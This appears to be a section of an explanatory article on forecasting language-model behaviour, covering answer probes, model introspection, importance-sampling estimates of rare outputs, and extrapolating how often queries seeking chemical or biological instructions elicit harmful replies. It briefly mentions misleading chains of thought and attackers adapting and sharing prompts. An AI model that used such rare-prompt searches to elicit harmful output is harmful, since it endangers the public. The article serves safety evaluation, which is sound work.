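A probe may also succeed only because the model is about to write the answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tracked how well a probe could read a model's final answer in the tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion. The probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before that point, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before it. When the model was about to mention a possible answer in the middle of its reasoning, the probes recovered that upcoming word far better than the final answer. This held for two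 families of models, but in one test with a different model and task, the final answer was easier to read.

Other evidence suggests that the outcome is sometimes settled much earlier. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites work in which activations indicated whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing its reasoning. Stopping the model at that point reduced accuracy little or not at all, so for those questions a probe makes it possible to get the answer without generating the rest of the reasoning, though it doesn't predict what that text would have been.

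How early a probe can forecast a reply matters most for safety. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) proposes forecasting harmful replies from activations during the prompt and the chain of thought, because the written reasoning may be misleading. A probe that predicts only the next word would leave the operator almost no time to intervene.

### Asking the model about itself

A language model can also predict its own behaviour in words. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues studied whether models can do this by something like introspection. To show that, a model has to predict its own behaviour better than other models predict it, because a similar model trained on similar text might make the same correct predictions.

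*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports that Binder and colleagues' models showed strong signs of introspection only after fine-tuning. The paper controls for how similar two models are and finds no introspection about the models' knowledge of language. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which models were trained to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly. The estimates were satisfactory on familiar tasks but poor on new ones.

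At present, a model's description of what it will do is weaker evidence than a probe or a record of its past results. For a single prompt, running a copy of the model gives better evidence than any of these.

### Why random tests miss rare outputs

Developers often worry most about outputs that almost never occur. If an output has a probability of one in a billion per prompt, a test of 65,536 random prompts has about a 0.007% chance of producing it. The developer will almost certainly see no cases, just as they would if the probability were one in a billion billion. Even a billion prompts would produce no cases 37% of the time. Estimating the probability to within about 10% requires around 100 cases, or about 100 billion prompts.

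In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods that need less computation. The goal was to estimate how often a particular token would have the highest logit when a model was given random prompts. The prompts came from eight artificial sources, such as random Spanish words or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters. The models were small transformers with one, two and four layers, and they used greedy decoding, so the only randomness was in the prompts. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts. Each method could use only about 65,536 runs.

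Importance sampling uses prompts that are more likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the normal probability of a prompt and q(x) is its probability in the test, each success counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

P(output) = E_q[ (p(x)/q(x)) · 1(output occurs) ]

Suppose an output occurs only when the prompt ends in a word that appears there once in a million prompts, and then only once in a thousand times. Its probability is one in a billion. A tester who puts the word at the end of half of 65,536 prompts will see the output about 33 times. Each occurrence is weighted by the word's normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. The estimate is therefore 33 × 0.000002 / 65,536, or about one in a billion.

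The tester first has to find which prompts to favour. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses the network's gradients to calculate how much each token in the prompt raises the target's logit on average. Another starts with a random prompt and replaces one token at a time, tending to keep changes that raise the logit. Unlike the first method, this one can find combinations of tokens that affect the logit only when they appear together.

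Another approach estimates an output's probability from the model's activations, without finding any prompt that produces the output. Wu and Hilton recorded the activations just before the logits and split each set into two uncorrelated parts. They combined the first part from every prompt with the second part from every other prompt, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the output requires both parts to be unusually large, and each is large in one prompt out of 10,000. Among 65,536 prompts, each part will be large in about 6.6, but both will almost never be large in the same prompt. The recombined set contains about 43 samples where both are large, which gives the right estimate of one in 100 million, provided the two parts are independent.

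Wu and Hilton report squared errors on a logarithmic scale. Converted into typical factors by which the estimates were too high or too low, they are:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, one replacement at a time | 6 | 6 | 5 |

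An estimate that is off by a factor of five is impressive for an event that random testing would miss altogether, but it is still rough. Estimates from the activations were worse than those from importance sampling, and Wu and Hilton found that extra samples helped only up to a point, because the two parts weren't truly independent.

They still consider the activation approach promising, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find a prompt that produces the output. Their extreme example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen result, but treating the function's output as random immediately gives that result a probability of about 1 in 2^256.

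These experiments cover only single tokens and artificial prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends importance sampling to whole replies. For a given prompt, the method steers the model towards harmful replies and then corrects the probability estimate for the steering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches among activations instead of prompts. It also warns that finding one failure doesn't show how often it happens.

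### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer may be able to test thousands of queries before a release, while the public will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests towards use on that larger scale. They measure the probability that each query will produce a bad reply, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that looks harmless in one test might produce a bad reply once in 10,000 attempts, and these small probabilities help researchers estimate how risky the worst future queries will be.

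They take the ten highest probabilities in the test and fit a curve to them. If Q(n) is the highest probability one would expect among n queries, the curve is

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k come from the fit. This form follows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. For illustration, suppose −ln Q halves whenever the number of queries grows tenfold:

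| Queries | −ln Q | Highest probability of a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

The model would look completely safe in a test of 100 queries, but someone who sent 100,000 would probably find one that gets an unsafe response about once in every seven tries.

Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions, then measured the probability that several Claude models would reply with a specific harmful sentence. They used up to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50,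 so some of the misses must have been much larger. A simpler method, which fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the queries, was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, any reply containing a telltale keyword counted as harmful. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the best query would succeed in more than half its attempts.

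Many weak queries can be as dangerous as one strong one. If each query has probability p_i of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is

1 − Π_i (1 − p_i)

If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 39%, even though no single query is likely to. Forecasts of this combined probability were off by a factor of about 20 on average, even with 1,000 test queries.

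### When the prompts change

The probability of a rare output depends on the prompts as well as the model. In the earlier example, if the rare word became a thousand times more common, the output's probability would rise from one in a billion to one in a million. A tester who knew about the change could correct the estimate without running the model again, by using the new p(x) for the same 33 cases. Without that knowledge, the tester would be left with an estimate a thousand times too low.

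Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that future queries will resemble the test queries and that only the number will grow. They didn't test what happens when the queries change, but they point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. If someone finds a prompt that works and posts it online, others can reuse it, and it will no longer be as rare as one in a billion queries.

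Wu and Hilton suggest drawing test prompts from a range so broad that every possible future prompt has at least a tiny chance of being picked. If a catastrophic output has practically no chance of occurring anywhere in that range, the exact mix of future prompts matters less. But this would require measuring probabilities far smaller than one in a billion, and no existing method has been accurate at that scale on a large model.

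### Whether larger models are easier to forecast

If unpredictability came mainly from the number of parameters, forecasts should get worse as models grow. For success on individual questions, Zhou and colleagues mostly found the opposite:

| Model | Questions right | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 22% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 46% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
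| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 68% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion (reasoning) | 35% | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion (reasoning) | 75% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Among the Llama models, the largest was the easiest to forecast on both familiar and new benchmarks. One likely reason is that small models fail erratically. The oldest models in the study often repeated the question instead of answering it. The models trained to reason step by step were much harder to forecast on a new benchmark, and the larger ones were no easier than the smaller ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make strong models fail, which leaves a forecaster few failures to learn from. That shortage is probably worse for today's models, which are far stronger than any of these.

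The comparison also depends on how predictability is measured. Someone who always predicted failure for the smallest Llama would be right 78% of the time, while someone who always predicted success for the largest would be right 68% of the time. By that measure, the small model is more predictable simply because it fails so often.

The evidence on rare outputs comes only from Wu and Hilton's tiny transformers. Two of their three main methods were less accurate with four layers than with one, and the third was slightly more accurate. People's intuitions about models may get worse as the models get larger. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite studies in which people were barely better than chance at predicting GPT-4's success, and in which people who had used a model overestimated how well it would do on other questions, especially if the model was large.

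### Weather and climate

These forecasts resemble those of climate scientists, who can predict that July will be warmer than January without predicting whether it will rain on July 14. Likewise, a forecaster can know that a model gets 90% of certain questions right without knowing how it will word any answer. In both cases, the average can be stable even when small differences change the details.

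Probabilities are easier to estimate for a language model than for the weather in one respect. Meteorologists have to run many approximate simulations with slightly different starting points, whereas someone with a language model can run the model itself thousands of times on the same prompt, changing only the random seed, and count how often each output occurs. The model also computes the exact probability of each possible next token.

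In other respects, language models are harder to forecast than the climate. Climate scientists can rely on physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, that hold even under conditions nobody has observed. Researchers know of no comparable law that determines how often a model will be right on an unfamiliar kind of question, which is why forecasts lose accuracy on new benchmarks. The extreme-value method has the same weakness as a flood estimate based on a century of records, which is reliable only if the climate stays the same. People who want a harmful reply also keep searching for a prompt that produces it, whereas storms don't hit weak buildings on purpose.
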